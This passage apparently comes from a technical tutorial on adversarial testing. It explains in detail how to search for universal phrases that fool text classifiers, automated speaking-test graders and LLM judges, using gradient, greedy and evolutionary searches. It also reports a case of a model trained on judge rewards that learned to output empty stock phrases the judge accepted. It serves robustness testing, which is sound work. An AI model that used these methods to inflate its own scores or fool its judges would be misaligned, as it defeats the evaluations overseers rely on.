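| Any word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| One of the 10 words with the closest embeddings | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
| A misspelling of the same word | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

For the same N, freely chosen words make the strongest attack when only the loss is considered, but misspellings rank first when preserving the original text's meaning also counts.

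These results depend on how well chrF matches human judgment. Michel and colleagues asked people to rate 900 pairs of French sentences from 0 (completely different meaning) to 5 (same meaning, with both sentences well formed). The ratings had a correlation of only 0.59 with chrF, though this was higher than for two other common measures. For misspellings alone, the correlation was 0.38. Because chrF compares characters, it also tends to favor attacks that keep most of them.

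It is even less suitable for added phrases, because the original characters all remain. "I loved every minute said nobody ever" scores about 0.84 against "I loved every minute", although the added words reverse the meaning. In the French ratings, 90% of the pairs that people considered essentially equal in meaning scored above 0.78, so a tester who used 0.78 as the threshold would wrongly accept the added phrase as preserving the meaning.

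The usual alternative to edit distance is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent whole texts. The *cosine similarity* of two texts measures how closely their embeddings point in the same direction. Tran compared this measure with edit distance on 313 pairs of original and altered texts, using another language model to judge whether each pair had the same meaning. The correlation with these judgments was 0.57 for cosine similarity and −0.37 for edit distance.

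However, cosine similarity works less well for very small changes. Qureshi, Rice and Wolpert (2026), in *Distance-to-Distance Ratio*, took 500 excerpts, averaging 46 words, from two books and replaced one, two or three words in each with synonyms or random words. When the embedding was an average over all tokens, the similarity scores for synonyms and random words were almost the same, because more than 40 of the 46 words hadn't changed. Adding a short phrase to a long document also leaves most of the text unchanged, so a high cosine similarity is weak evidence that the phrase is harmless. Qureshi and colleagues propose a measure that separates synonyms from random words better, but it only works for texts of equal length and so can't yet handle added words.

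Edit counts also ignore fluency and visibility. Six words that form a natural closing sentence count the same as six unrelated ones, and a reader is more likely to notice a stray word than a doubled space. Recent work on substitution attacks therefore reports several measures. *LBA* (2026) gives the share of changed words, the cosine similarity, the increase in grammatical errors and the *perplexity*, which measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. It also reports how often the language model GPT-4o still assigns the correct label to the attacked text. This check is the closest to the definition of an adversarial example, but it is reliable only if the attack hasn't also fooled GPT-4o.

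### Small in edits, large in embeddings

A few edits to a text can cause a very large change in the numbers inside the model. To measure this, Raina and Gales compared replacing six words in a tweet with an artificial attack on the same classifier, which changed the embeddings directly and could move each number by at most 0.1. The two attacks were almost equally effective, with fooling rates of 0.77 and 0.73.

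They measured each change by its l₂ size, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, and its l∞ size, which is the largest change to any single number.

| Attack on tweets | Average l₂ size | Average l∞ size |
|---|---|---|
| Six replaced words | 50.2 | 3.26 |
| Direct change to the embeddings | 5.35 | 0.08 |

The replaced words moved the embeddings more than nine times as far in total, and their largest single change was about 40 times as large. On the other four datasets, the l₂ sizes differed by factors of about 9 to 13.

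The gap arises because swapping a word replaces its whole embedding, while the artificial attack makes tiny changes to every number in the embedding, each chosen for its effect on the loss. An embedding limit that suits the artificial attack would therefore exclude most real edits. Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem in *SemRoDe* for training methods that protect a model only against small embedding changes. Word substitutions often go beyond the limit, into regions the model never saw in training.

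Embedding distance has a further drawback when the attack adds words. Adding one word at the start shifts all the others by one position, so comparing the texts position by position would show changes almost everywhere, even though the edit count is only 1.

### Why the edit count is still useful

An edit count is easier to reproduce than any of the alternatives. Once the unit is clear, anyone can check the count without running a model. Cosine similarity depends on the model that produced the embeddings, and perplexity depends on the language model that calculated it, so figures from two papers may not be comparable for either measure.

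Another advantage of counting edits is that a universal phrase has the same size for every input, so a tester can set the limit before the search begins and know that every later use will respect it. The similarity between the original and the attacked text varies by input. In cases like the speaking test, the edit count also reflects how much the candidate has to memorise. Some defenses can guarantee a correct prediction against any attack below a certain number of edits, and applying that guarantee requires measuring the attack in edits.

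A tester who counts edits also has to confirm that the correct answer stays the same, which addresses the objection about meaning. Tran even sees the weak link between edit distance and meaning as an advantage, because a judge's finding that two texts mean the same is more informative when the edit distance shows that the wording has really changed. A correlation of −0.37 is weak enough for the two measures to complement each other, though they aren't quite as independent as Tran describes.

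Visibility is harder to measure, because a count of edits cannot show whether a reader would notice them. If people read the inputs, the tester has to ask some of those readers whether they notice the edits.

A tester should also avoid reporting a single value of N, since a large one can make almost any attack look strong. Raina and Gales plot the effect of their attacks against N, so readers can compare the attacks at whatever value matters to them. A tester can also measure how many edits an attack needs to succeed. In an example from Formento and colleagues, changing a text's label took one word replacement before they trained the classifier to resist substitutions and four afterwards.

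## Finding the phrase with the model's gradients

After fixing the number of added words, N, a tester has to choose which words to add. There are too many combinations to try them all, but with white-box access the tester can use the model's gradients to pick out the few words worth trying. Wallace and colleagues developed the best-known gradient-based search for their 2019 attacks.

### Minimising an average loss

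Suppose the tester wants to push texts towards a target label t. Write p + x for the phrase p followed by the text x, and J(p + x, t) for the loss measured against t. An attack on one text x looks for the phrase that minimises

J(p + x, t)

A universal attack takes texts x₁, …, x_M whose correct label isn't t and looks for the one phrase that minimises their average loss:

(1/M) · [ J(p + x₁, t) + … + J(p + x_M, t) ]

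A word that works on only one text barely improves the average, so the search favors words that work across the whole set. If any wrong label is acceptable, the tester instead maximizes the average loss for the correct labels. If the model is a grader, the tester maximizes the average mark.

The loss changes smoothly with the phrase's embeddings, so its gradient can guide the search. Counting the texts that the phrase fools would be more direct, but a tiny change to an embedding usually changes none of the predicted labels, so the gradient of the count is zero almost everywhere.

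A phrase with a lower loss can still fool the model on fewer inputs. Suppose one phrase raises the probability of "negative" to 45% on each of ten positive reviews, while another raises it to 90% on six of them and leaves it at 10% on the other four. With the usual loss for classifiers, the negative logarithm of the target label's probability, the first phrase has an average loss of 0.80 and the second 0.98. The search therefore ranks the first phrase higher, even though it fools the model on none of the reviews and the second fools it on six. A tester with several good phrases should choose among them by fooling rate.

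### The search, step by step

To find a phrase that goes in front of every text, Wallace and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. Fill all N places with a neutral word, so that a three-word phrase starts as "the the the".
2. Put the phrase in front of every text in a batch, run the model, and compute the gradient of the average loss with respect to the embedding of each word in the phrase.
3. For each place, use the gradient to estimate how every word in the vocabulary would change the loss, and keep the k most promising words as candidates.
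4. Going from left to right, try the candidates in the model and keep the one with the lowest average loss.
5. Repeat from step 2 with another batch until the phrase settles.

Step 2 can average the gradients because every text in the batch now begins with the same N words. Whatever its length, each text yields one gradient for each of those N positions, and all the gradients have the same number of entries, so the search can average them position by position across the batch.

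The starting word makes little difference. Wallace and colleagues also began with the word closest to the average of all embeddings and got similar results. When they restarted the search several times from random points, the final losses were about the same, and they concluded that many effective phrases exist.

### Estimating the effect of every word

Step 3 is what makes the search affordable. Let e be the embedding of the word now in one of the places, g the average gradient there, and e′ the embedding of a possible replacement. Then

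new loss ≈ old loss + (e′ − e) · g

The dot means multiplying each number in e′ − e by the matching number in g and adding up the products. If the result is negative, the formula predicts a lower loss, so the search looks for the word with the lowest result. The formula is a first-order approximation, which assumes that the loss changes at the same rate all the way from the old word to the new one.

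The idea comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which used it mainly to change letters in news items, with a separate search for each item. One run of the model and one gradient computation are enough to estimate the effect of every possible change, whereas testing the changes directly takes a new run for each.

The term e · g is the same for every candidate, so it can be dropped without changing the ranking. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020), which uses the same replacement step to tamper with training data, ranks words by e′ · g alone. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, each represented by 300 numbers, that takes three million multiplications. Wallace and colleagues note that scoring the whole vocabulary took less computation than a single run of any model they attacked.

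Here is a small case with invented numbers. The phrase has one word, "the", with the embedding (1, 1). The batch contains two positive reviews, and the target label is "negative". The gradient is (−0.4, 0.1) for review A and (0.2, 0.3) for review B, so the average is (−0.1, 0.2). The vocabulary offers three other words:

| Candidate | Embedding e′ | e′ − e | Estimated change, review A | Estimated change, review B | Average |
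|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | (3, 1) | (2, 0) | −0.8 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| table | (1, −1) | (0, −2) | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Tuesday | (2, 0) | (1, −1) | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

For "table", the average is 0 × (−0.1) + (−2) × 0.2 = −0.4. An attacker targeting only review A would choose "green", which has the largest estimated effect on that review. But "green" makes review B harder to fool, so the universal search, which uses the average, ranks "table" first, "Tuesday" second and "green" last.

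These are only estimates. Suppose the average loss with "the" is 2.0, and the formula predicts 1.6 for "table" and 1.7 for "Tuesday". When the tester runs the model with each word, the actual losses are 1.8 and 1.5, so "Tuesday" is the better choice. A loss of 1.5 still means a probability of only about 22% for "negative", so the search computes a new gradient with "Tuesday" in place and continues.

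Such errors are normal, because the estimate is most accurate close to the current word and most words are not close. In the example, "table" is 2 units from "the", while "Tuesday" is only 1.4 units from it. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method that uses gradients to find tokens a language model handles badly, limits its search to a small neighborhood for this reason.

### Testing candidates and keeping several phrases

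The usual remedy for rough estimates is to run the model on more than one candidate. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* tests the 50 best-scored words for each place in the phrase. For film reviews, Wallace and colleagues tested 20 and found that testing more candidates greatly improved the attack. The estimate for each place also assumes that the other words in the phrase stay the same, so using the estimates to replace every word at once could give a poor combination. Testing candidates in the model one place at a time corrects for this, because each test includes the earlier replacements.

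*Beam search* keeps several unfinished phrases instead of one. With a beam size of 5 and 20 candidates per position, the search tests 20 words in the first position and keeps the best five phrases. It then tests 20 words in the second position of each, which makes 100 phrases, and again keeps the best five. This way, the search can keep a word that is mediocre alone until it finds another that goes well with it. A three-word phrase takes 20 + 100 + 100 = 220 runs of the model per batch, compared with 60 when the search keeps only one phrase.

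Wallace and colleagues found that beam search gave little or no improvement against classifiers, and they used a beam size of 1 for their word-level attacks on these models. It helped a great deal on reading comprehension, where the phrase has to make the model pick out a particular answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues also got better results with beam search when they changed several letters in one news item, especially when they required the model to be confident in its wrong label.

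The benefit of beam search is less clear in a recent replication on film reviews. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) reused the published code and lowered a model's accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 8.6% by adding three words. Without beam search, accuracy fell to 13.1%, a difference of 20 of 444 reviews. For a classifier, it therefore seems sensible to start with a beam size of 1, use the runs to test more candidates, and widen the beam only if the result is close to a limit that matters.

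### Stepping through embedding space

Another method moves the words' embeddings along the gradient. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues adapted this approach from images, where Moosavi-Dezfooli had earlier introduced the universal pattern. Their search starts with random words. It moves each word's embedding a step along the gradient, then replaces the word with the one whose embedding is most similar to the resulting point. It does this for one text after another, though it can also use batches. Researchers call the method *projected gradient descent* because each step ends by projecting the new point back onto the vocabulary.

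They attacked three classifiers that sort news items into four topics. All three are LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads a text word by word and updates a running summary. The plain version uses only its final summary. Another averages the summaries from every position, and a bidirectional one reads the text both forwards and backwards. The phrase came first in each item:

| Words added | Accuracy, plain LSTM | Accuracy, averaging LSTM | Accuracy, bidirectional LSTM |
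|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4% | 92.8% | 93.2% |
| 1 | 49.7% | 87.9% | 89.1% |
| 3 | 25.4% | 25.2% | 28.5% |
| 5 | 25.8% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

The four topics are equally common, so a model that gives every item the same label is 25% accurate. The phrases brought the models close to this by pushing items towards "science and technology". Five random words lowered accuracy by only about 5%. Two of these models would have looked fairly robust in a test with a single word, but three words were enough to defeat them.

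Wallace and colleagues tried a version that picks the nearest word by ordinary straight-line distance. With α as the size of the step, it chooses the word closest to e − αg. Expanding the squared distance shows that this is the word with the lowest value of

(e′ − e) · g + ‖e′ − e‖² / 2α

where ‖e′ − e‖ is the distance between the two embeddings. The first part is exactly the linear estimate. The second is a penalty for distant words, which shrinks as the step grows. In the example above, a step of α = 1 leads to (1.1, 0.8), where the nearest word is still "the", and nothing changes. A step of 5 selects "Tuesday", and a step of 20 selects "table", as the linear estimate does.

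The penalty is reasonable because the estimate is less reliable for distant words, but it makes the result depend on a step size whose best value isn't known in advance. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Goldblum and colleagues, 2023) describes how such a search can get stuck if the neighboring words are far away and the step is badly tuned. The paper's method, one of several later alternatives, keeps the point between the words from one step to the next, so small steps can add up.

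Wallace and colleagues preferred the linear approximation for a practical reason: it converged faster. They don't report that it found stronger phrases in the end. Arockiaraj and colleagues give a direct comparison for three-word phrases on film reviews:

| Search | Accuracy, positive reviews | Accuracy, negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 91.0% | 89.3% |
| Linear approximation | 8.6% | 9.3% |
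| Small step, then nearest word | 68.0% | 39.0% |
| Random words, chosen by their loss | 11.3% | 20.3% |

The nearest-word search did much worse than the linear one. The small step may be part of the reason, since Behjati and colleagues settled on a larger step and easily fooled their models.

Random search did surprisingly well. It samples words from the vocabulary without using the gradient, runs the model with them, and keeps those that do the most damage. On positive reviews, it came within three points of the gradient search. But Arockiaraj and colleagues allowed words that express an opinion, which are common in film reviews. Adding "bad" three times, with no search, cut accuracy to 37.8%. If such words were excluded, effective words would be rarer and the gradient should help more. Arockiaraj and colleagues also measured accuracy only on the development set, the part of the data on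 which Wallace and colleagues searched for their phrases, so the low figures may not hold on other reviews. Even so, a tester who credits the gradient with a result should compare it with a random search that uses the same number of model runs.

### The results of 2019

Wallace and colleagues attacked models that are now of historical interest. For film reviews, they used bidirectional LSTMs. For pairs of sentences, they used ESIM, which is also built from LSTMs, and the Decomposable Attention model, which compares the two sentences word by word. They searched for phrases on the development set and measured accuracy on separate test data.

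The three-word phrase that lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% had a fooling rate of at least 66%. Another three-word phrase lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Ebrahimi and colleagues had used the same kind of gradient on the same collection of reviews to replace words with near-synonyms of the same part of speech. With one or two replacements per review, they could fool their classifier on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. The models were different, but most of the gap probably comes from being free to add any word except the barred sentiment words.

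Another sentiment model used ELMo, which computes a word's embedding from its letters and its context. It has no fixed table of word embeddings to score, so Wallace and colleagues searched over characters instead. Adding one made-up four-character word cut accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%.

For sentence pairs, they added one word to the start of the second sentence. They averaged the gradients of ESIM and the Decomposable Attention model, so that the search looked for words that would fool both. These are the average results for the five strongest words per label:

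| Correct label | ESIM, before | ESIM, after | Decomposable Attention, before | Decomposable Attention, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | 89.5% | 0.8% | 89.5% | 0.5% |
| Neither | 84.6% | 3.8% | 79.7% | 16.0% |
| Contradicts | 86.3% | 78.3% | 84.8% | 66.6% |

The attack nearly wiped out one label and did modest harm to another, so an average over all labels would hide both facts.

For the label "follows", random sampling worked almost as well as the linear approximation. When Arockiaraj and colleagues repeated this experiment, the best randomly sampled word lowered accuracy from 91.0% to 0.6%, and the linear approximation lowered it to 0.1%. If the phrase is only one word long, a tester can also find the best word for a batch with certainty by running the model on every word in the vocabulary. Gradients become valuable with longer phrases, because the number of combinations multiplies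 with each added word.

### Keeping unsuitable words out

The search can choose any words that lower the loss, including words that change the correct answer. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes using the same search to attack RoBERTa, a more recent language model, trained here to check facts. The most effective additions were often "not", "neither" and "nowhere". Adding "not" to a claim changes its meaning, so the model's new label may well be right.

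The topic attack by Behjati and colleagues has a milder form of the problem. Their ten-word phrase contains "tech" and "astrobiology", which belong in science news. Adding one such word to the start of a football report shouldn't change its topic, but with ten of them it's less clear that the topic should stay the same.

A tester can remove unsuitable words from the vocabulary before step 3 scores it. This takes almost no computation, and the search then looks for the best phrase among the remaining words.

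The vocabulary also contains tokens that aren't words, such as word endings and the markers a model uses to separate sentences. A phrase built from these may be impossible to type, or the model may split it into different tokens when it is entered as ordinary text. For models whose tokens can be pieces of words, Wallace and colleagues converted the phrase back to text after each replacement and split it into tokens again. This rarely disrupted the search when the phrase was short.

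### Choosing the length

A longer phrase gives the search more freedom but is easier to notice. On positive film reviews, Wallace and colleagues reduced the model's accuracy to 46% with one word, 29.1% with three and 13% with ten. The first word lowered accuracy by 40 points, the next two by about 8 points each, and the last seven by only about 2 each. A three-word phrase would therefore be enough to show someone testing that model most of its weakness.

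In *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022) attacked a model that warns consumers about unfair clauses in online platforms' terms of service. A company might want to keep such a model from detecting its unfair clauses. The model was LEGAL-BERT, a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. Xu and colleagues trained it on 40 contracts, searched for phrases on another 40 and tested them on the remaining 20, which contain about 400 unfair clauses. Splitting by contract matters because clauses from the same document can resemble each other.

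They used the search of Wallace and colleagues to find phrases of 3, 5 and 8 tokens that make unfair clauses look fair. In one set of searches any token was allowed, and in another they skipped word fragments and special markers. With the phrase at the start of the clause, the model still recognised this share of the unfair clauses:

| Tokens added | Any token allowed | Fragments and markers skipped |
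|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1% | 80.1% |
| 3 | 56.7% | 58.4% |
| 5 | 31.4% | 37.1% |
| 8 | 12.8% | 13.9% |

The starting figure is slightly uncertain, because the paper also gives 80.1% as the model's F1 score for unfair clauses, but the trend doesn't depend on that figure. In the right-hand column, the first three tokens each lowered the score by about 7 points, the next two by about 11 each, and the last three by about 8 each. Unlike with film reviews, the decline showed no sign of levelling off, so a test that stopped at three tokens would have badly underestimated the weakness. Skipping fragments weakened the attack by only 1 to 6 points.

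Xu and colleagues also searched for phrases that make fair clauses look unfair. Adding three tokens reduced accuracy on fair clauses from 97.7% to 69.8%, and adding eight reduced it to 9.0%. But the three-token phrase includes "not liable", and a clause that limits a company's liability may really be unfair, so part of the three-token result could come from the model correctly classifying the altered clauses.

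To test whether longer phrases are easier to notice, the researchers showed 19 people groups of four sentences and asked which one had been altered. People generally found longer phrases more often. They also found phrases from the unrestricted search more easily than those made without fragments, with 21% higher accuracy on average, and some said that apparent spelling mistakes stood out in a legal text. With so few participants, these figures are rough, but they suggest that an attacker who expects human readers would accept a phrase that is a few points less effective in order to use ordinary words.

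## Finding the phrase from the model's outputs alone

A tester with black-box access can add a word to some texts, send them to the model and see whether the scores rise, but has no gradient to show which words are promising. *Greedy search* builds a whole phrase by repeating these steps. Raina and colleagues used it to find the six words for the speaking test, and it later worked against language models that judge other texts.

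### Adding the best word and keeping it

The search needs a list of candidate words, V, and a set of texts x₁, …, x_M. It starts with an empty phrase and proceeds as follows.

1. Add each candidate word in turn to the end of the phrase, put the result after every text, and have the model score the lengthened texts.
2. Keep the word that gives the highest average score.
3. Repeat until the phrase has N words.

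If p is the phrase so far, the next word is the w in V that maximises

(1/M) · [ F(x₁ + p + w) + … + F(x_M + p + w) ]

where F is the model's score. For a classifier, F can be the probability of the target label. If the service returns only a label, the average becomes the share of texts that get the target label. The first few words may leave that share at zero, and then the search has nothing to choose by.

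With a shortlist of 100 words, six positions and 200 answers, the greedy search makes 100 × 6 × 200 = 120,000 scorings, which takes two minutes at a thousand scorings per second. Trying every six-word sequence from the same shortlist would mean testing 100⁶ = 10¹² phrases, or 2 × 10¹⁴ scorings, which would take more than 6,000 years at the same rate. The number of scorings in the greedy search grows in proportion to the length of the phrase, so a seventh word adds another 20,000.

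This faster search can miss the best phrase because it never reconsiders a word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "green" raises the average mark to 3.60 and "table" raises it to 3.55. The search keeps "green" and finds that the best continuation is "green table", with 3.70. If "table Tuesday" would have given 3.90, the search misses it, because it dropped every phrase that starts with "table". Beam search reduces this risk, but a beam size of 5 would increase the six-word search from 120,000 scorings to 520,000.

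### Six words in a speaking test

Raina and colleagues attacked a grader for Linguaskill Business, an English test for non-native speakers. In the section they chose, candidates talk for up to 60 seconds on a set topic. A speech recogniser turns the answer into text, and BERT, a language model, gives each word an embedding that depends on the words around it. Further layers turn these embeddings into a mark from 0 to 6. The researchers trained ten copies of this grader on about 900 speakers and averaged the marks the copies gave.

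They attacked only the text because the text grader had 83% of the weight in the best combination of text, pronunciation and rhythm graders for the whole test.

To get a shortlist, they first built a simpler surrogate grader, which gives each word one fixed embedding whatever its context. They then ran the greedy search on the real grader with the 100 words that were most effective against the surrogate. The search used answers from 200 speakers, balanced by grade and first language. They tested the phrase on answers from 202 other speakers, which experts had also marked.

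Adding six words raised the mean mark from 3.49 to 4.33, and adding twenty raised it to about 5.7, while random phrases did not raise it. The share of candidates whose mark was within half a grade of the experts' mark fell from 59.9% to 27.2%.

The correlation between the grader's marks and the experts' marks fell only slightly, from 0.749 to 0.700. The phrase raises nearly every candidate's mark, so their ranking stays much the same. An operator who checks a grader only by its correlation with experts could overlook the attack. In a real test, where only a few candidates would use the phrase, those few would move ahead of the others.

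Raina and colleagues also tried two graders that work from features designed by experts instead of BERT's embeddings. One uses a statistical method called a Gaussian process, and the other uses a neural network. They searched for a separate six-word phrase against the Gaussian process grader and tried both phrases on all three graders:

| Grader | No phrase | Phrase found on the BERT grader | Phrase found on the Gaussian process grader |
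|---|---|---|---|
| BERT embeddings | 3.49 | 4.33 | 3.54 |
| Expert features, Gaussian process | 3.88 | 4.02 | 4.27 |
| Expert features, neural network | 3.70 | 3.84 | 4.23 |

Feature-based graders are less sensitive than the BERT grader, but much of their apparent resistance comes from testing them with a phrase made for the BERT grader. That phrase had little effect on either feature-based grader, while a phrase made for one of them, the Gaussian process grader, raised that grader's marks by 0.39 points and the other's by 0.53.

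The main limit on this attack is access to the grader. A candidate gets one mark per test and can't submit 120,000 answers, so the search requires a copy of the grader or a service that marks practice answers without limit. In *Grammatical Error Correction Systems for Automated Assessment*, Raina, Lu and Gales (2022) attacked the grammar correctors that language tests can use, with an added phrase instead of the replacements described earlier. Adding the phrase after every sentence made these programs miss errors, so the learner seemed more proficient.

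### Language models as judges

Developers often use one language model to rate the output of another, because human raters are slow and expensive. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* applied greedy search to such judges in 2024. The search ran on FlanT5-xl, a small model with 3 billion parameters, which scored news summaries or dialogue responses from 1 to 5.

The search used the expected score instead of the single most likely one:

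s = 1 · P(1) + 2 · P(2) + … + 5 · P(5)

where P(k) is the probability the judge assigns to score k. A judge that is 60% sure of a 4 and 40% sure of a 3 has an expected score of 3.6. If an added word shifts these figures to 70% and 30%, the expected score rises to 3.7, although the most likely score is still 4. This makes small improvements visible to the search.

The search needed only 40 summaries to find one set of phrases and 24 dialogue responses to find the other. The phrases consisted largely of words of praise, many of them rare, or words related to the quality being assessed. Adding four words raised the mean overall score for summaries from 3.73 to 4.74. Some of the phrases also raised scores from larger judges that were not used in the search.

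When the researchers used a gradient-based method to refine the finished greedy phrases for overall scores, the attacked texts rose less far up the ranking than before. The greedy phrases were already strong, so this doesn't show that greedy search would beat the gradient-based method if both started from scratch.

### Scoring compared with pairwise judgment

The same study attacked judges that compare two texts and say which is better. Such judges tend to favor one position, so the researchers asked about each pair in both orders. If F(i, j) is the probability that the judge prefers text i when i comes first, the result for the pair is

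p_ij = ½ · [ F(i, j) + 1 − F(j, i) ]

A text's pairwise measure is the average of these results over the texts it competes with, written here as a percentage. Without an attack, the mean over all texts is exactly 50, because whatever one text gains another loses. These are the results for four-word phrases, with a separate search for each row and each kind of judge:

| Quality judged | Score (1 to 5), before | Score, after | Pairwise measure, before | Pairwise measure, after |
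|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall | 3.73 | 4.74 | 50.00 | 51.34 |
| Summaries, consistency with the article | 3.88 | 4.35 | 50.00 | 57.10 |
| Dialogue, overall | 2.93 | 4.63 | 50.00 | 53.94 |
| Dialogue, continuity | 3.02 | 4.32 | 50.00 | 54.06 |

The two scales can't be compared directly, but both can be converted to ranks. Each article had 16 summaries, so an average summary ranks 8.5. In the overall assessment, four added words moved a summary to an average rank of 1.03 when the judge gave scores, but only to 7.96 when it compared pairs. The rank of 1.03 slightly exaggerates the effect, because the scores were close together before the attack. The 16 systems that wrote the summaries had average scores between 3.61 and 3.79, so a gain of 0.2 points could lift the worst above the best.

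The paper's explanation is that a scoring judge receives only the attacked text, so the phrase only has to push the input into a region that the model handles poorly and happens to score highly. In a comparison, the judge also receives a text without the phrase, and the phrase has to make the attacked text win regardless of what the other text is.

Another possible explanation for the gap between comparison and scoring is that the judge is asked in both orders. The phrase must make it more likely to answer "the first" when the attacked text comes first and less likely to do so when it comes second. The researchers tested this by repeating the search with the attacked summary always in the same position. A one-word phrase then gave an average rank of 6.17 when the attacked summary came first, compared with 7.48 when both orders counted. When it came second, a four-word phrase gave 7.06, compared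 with 7.96. These gains are small next to the gap between comparison and scoring, so the two orders explain little of it.

The comparing judge was much harder to fool than the scoring judge even when the two were equally accurate. For continuity in dialogue, both had a correlation of about 0.43 with human ratings, so a difference in accuracy does not fully explain why the scoring judge was easier to fool. The scoring judge was less accurate on the overall quality of summaries, where its correlation was 0.25, against 0.55 for the comparing judge.

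A weakness in the search may account for part of the difference. On the summaries, the first word of the overall phrase raised the pairwise measure to 52.80, the second lowered it to 46.48, the third raised it to 54.48, and the fourth lowered it to the 51.34 in the table. The algorithm adds a word at every step, even if every candidate lowers the measure, so a tester should save the best phrase of any length. A better search might produce a higher figure for comparison.

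In *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025) used gradients to optimise suffixes added to one of two competing answers. They found two small open judges, with 3 billion parameters each, highly susceptible. Having the judge compare answers hindered short phrases found by greedy search on FlanT5-xl, but it isn't a general safeguard.

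### Revising words that the search has already chosen

An *evolutionary search* avoids the main fault of greedy search because it can change any word at any time. Liu and colleagues used one on Jev, the 2026 commercial decision model described earlier. In each round, the search takes the 16 best suffixes so far and makes 64 altered copies by replacing, inserting, deleting, swapping or copying words, inserting random characters, or combining two suffixes. Each copy's score is the average probability of the wrong answer across ten documents, and the best 16 suffixes, old or new, go on to the next round. If ten rounds pass without improvement, the search makes more edits per copy.

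Jev's answers to identical requests vary slightly, so a suffix can appear to succeed by luck. The search therefore retests each apparent success three times and accepts the suffix only if at least two retests succeed. Any tester whose target gives variable outputs needs a similar check, because picking the best of thousands of noisy scores favors lucky ones. After accepting a suffix, the search tries to shorten it by deleting words, starting from the end.

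Revision matters because the finished suffixes depend on particular words in a particular order. Every altered version that Liu and colleagues tested reversed at most 4% of decisions on held-out documents, while the originals reversed 43%. A greedy search that starts from nothing would probably make little progress until most of the suffix was in place. Liu and colleagues started from a short seed text instead. On emails, the seed alone reversed 2 of 30 held-out decisions, and the suffix developed from it reversed 14.

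The search also used a small vocabulary of about 110 words for instructions, structure and framing. Running 2,000 queries on one email took about two minutes and cost about $0.10. At that rate, the 50,000 queries of a full universal search would take about an hour and cost $2.50, though longer documents cost more. Fixed instructions to give the wrong answer, written without any search, changed none of Jev's correct decisions in 10,240 tests on emails, so testing with those alone would have made the model seem robust.

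### Judges and essay graders in 2025 and 2026

Newer judges still have this weakness, but its size depends heavily on the judge and on what the attacker adds.

An old phrase may have little effect on a newer judge. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) took a phrase that the 2024 study had found for dialogue and added it to answers from three language models. The judge, Command R+ (104 billion parameters), rated the answers from 1 to 10. The average ratings rose from 7.29 to 7.41, from 7.83 to 7.92 and from 8.06 to 8.17. These gains are hardly larger than the standard deviations across repeated runs, which were 0.04 to 0.10.

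This shows that the old phrase is weak against Command R+, but a phrase made for that judge might do better. Alazraki and colleagues considered a new greedy search infeasible because it would take 4 billion calls to the judge. That figure assumes 20,000 candidate words and four positions, which implies 50,000 training examples. The size of the training set is a bigger obstacle than the method. With the 40 texts used in 2024, the same search would need 3.2 million calls, and a shortlist of 100 words would reduce that to 16,000.

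Other studies let a fixed text stand in for the entire answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across the problem by accident. They were training a language model with rewards from a judge, and the model stopped solving problems and produced only stock phrases that usually open a solution. The judge kept accepting them. The researchers then tested ten such strings, including single punctuation marks and a blank space, on judges that see the question and a correct reference answer. None of the strings contains an answer, so every acceptance is an error:

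| Judge | Accepted, average over strings and datasets | Accepted, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |

Two judges that Zhao and colleagues retrained on similar empty openings accepted almost none of the strings.

Fooling a judge is harder when the attacker adds the string to a wrong solution than when the string replaces the solution. Li, Wu and Liu (2025) measured both attacks in *AdvJudge-Zero*. They generated short strings from words to which the judge assigned high probability at the start of a solution, which requires access to its next-word probabilities, and kept the strings that changed its verdict. For 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, more than 90% of questions had at least one string that the judge accepted in place of an answer.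 However, a pool could contain hundreds of strings, and a universal attack uses only one. The median string succeeded on 30.3% of questions.

When Li and colleagues kept the wrong solutions and added the strings to them, Omni-Judge, a specialised mathematics judge, accepted 58.1%. Llama-3.2-3B accepted 27.5%, the Qwen and Gemma judges at most 23%, and two other specialised judges none. Results for replaced answers are therefore a poor predictor of how a judge will handle a phrase added to real work.

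Small details of the set-up can also decide the result. Liu (2026), in *Adversarial Cues in Decision Models Used as Judges*, gave Jev 200 answers that mention the correct number early on but give a wrong number as the final answer. The instructions told Jev to grade only the final answer. Adding one punctuation mark between the two numbers raised wrong acceptances from 2 to 52. When Liu sent the same information with the parts of the request in a different order, Jev accepted none of the answers, with or without the mark. GPT-6 Sol, a general language model from OpenAI, made no such errors in either order, though a few of its responses were missing. An attacker has to know the correct number to build these answers, so they are an unlikely way to cheat. But the effect of reordering shows that a tester should send requests in exactly the form the deployed system uses.

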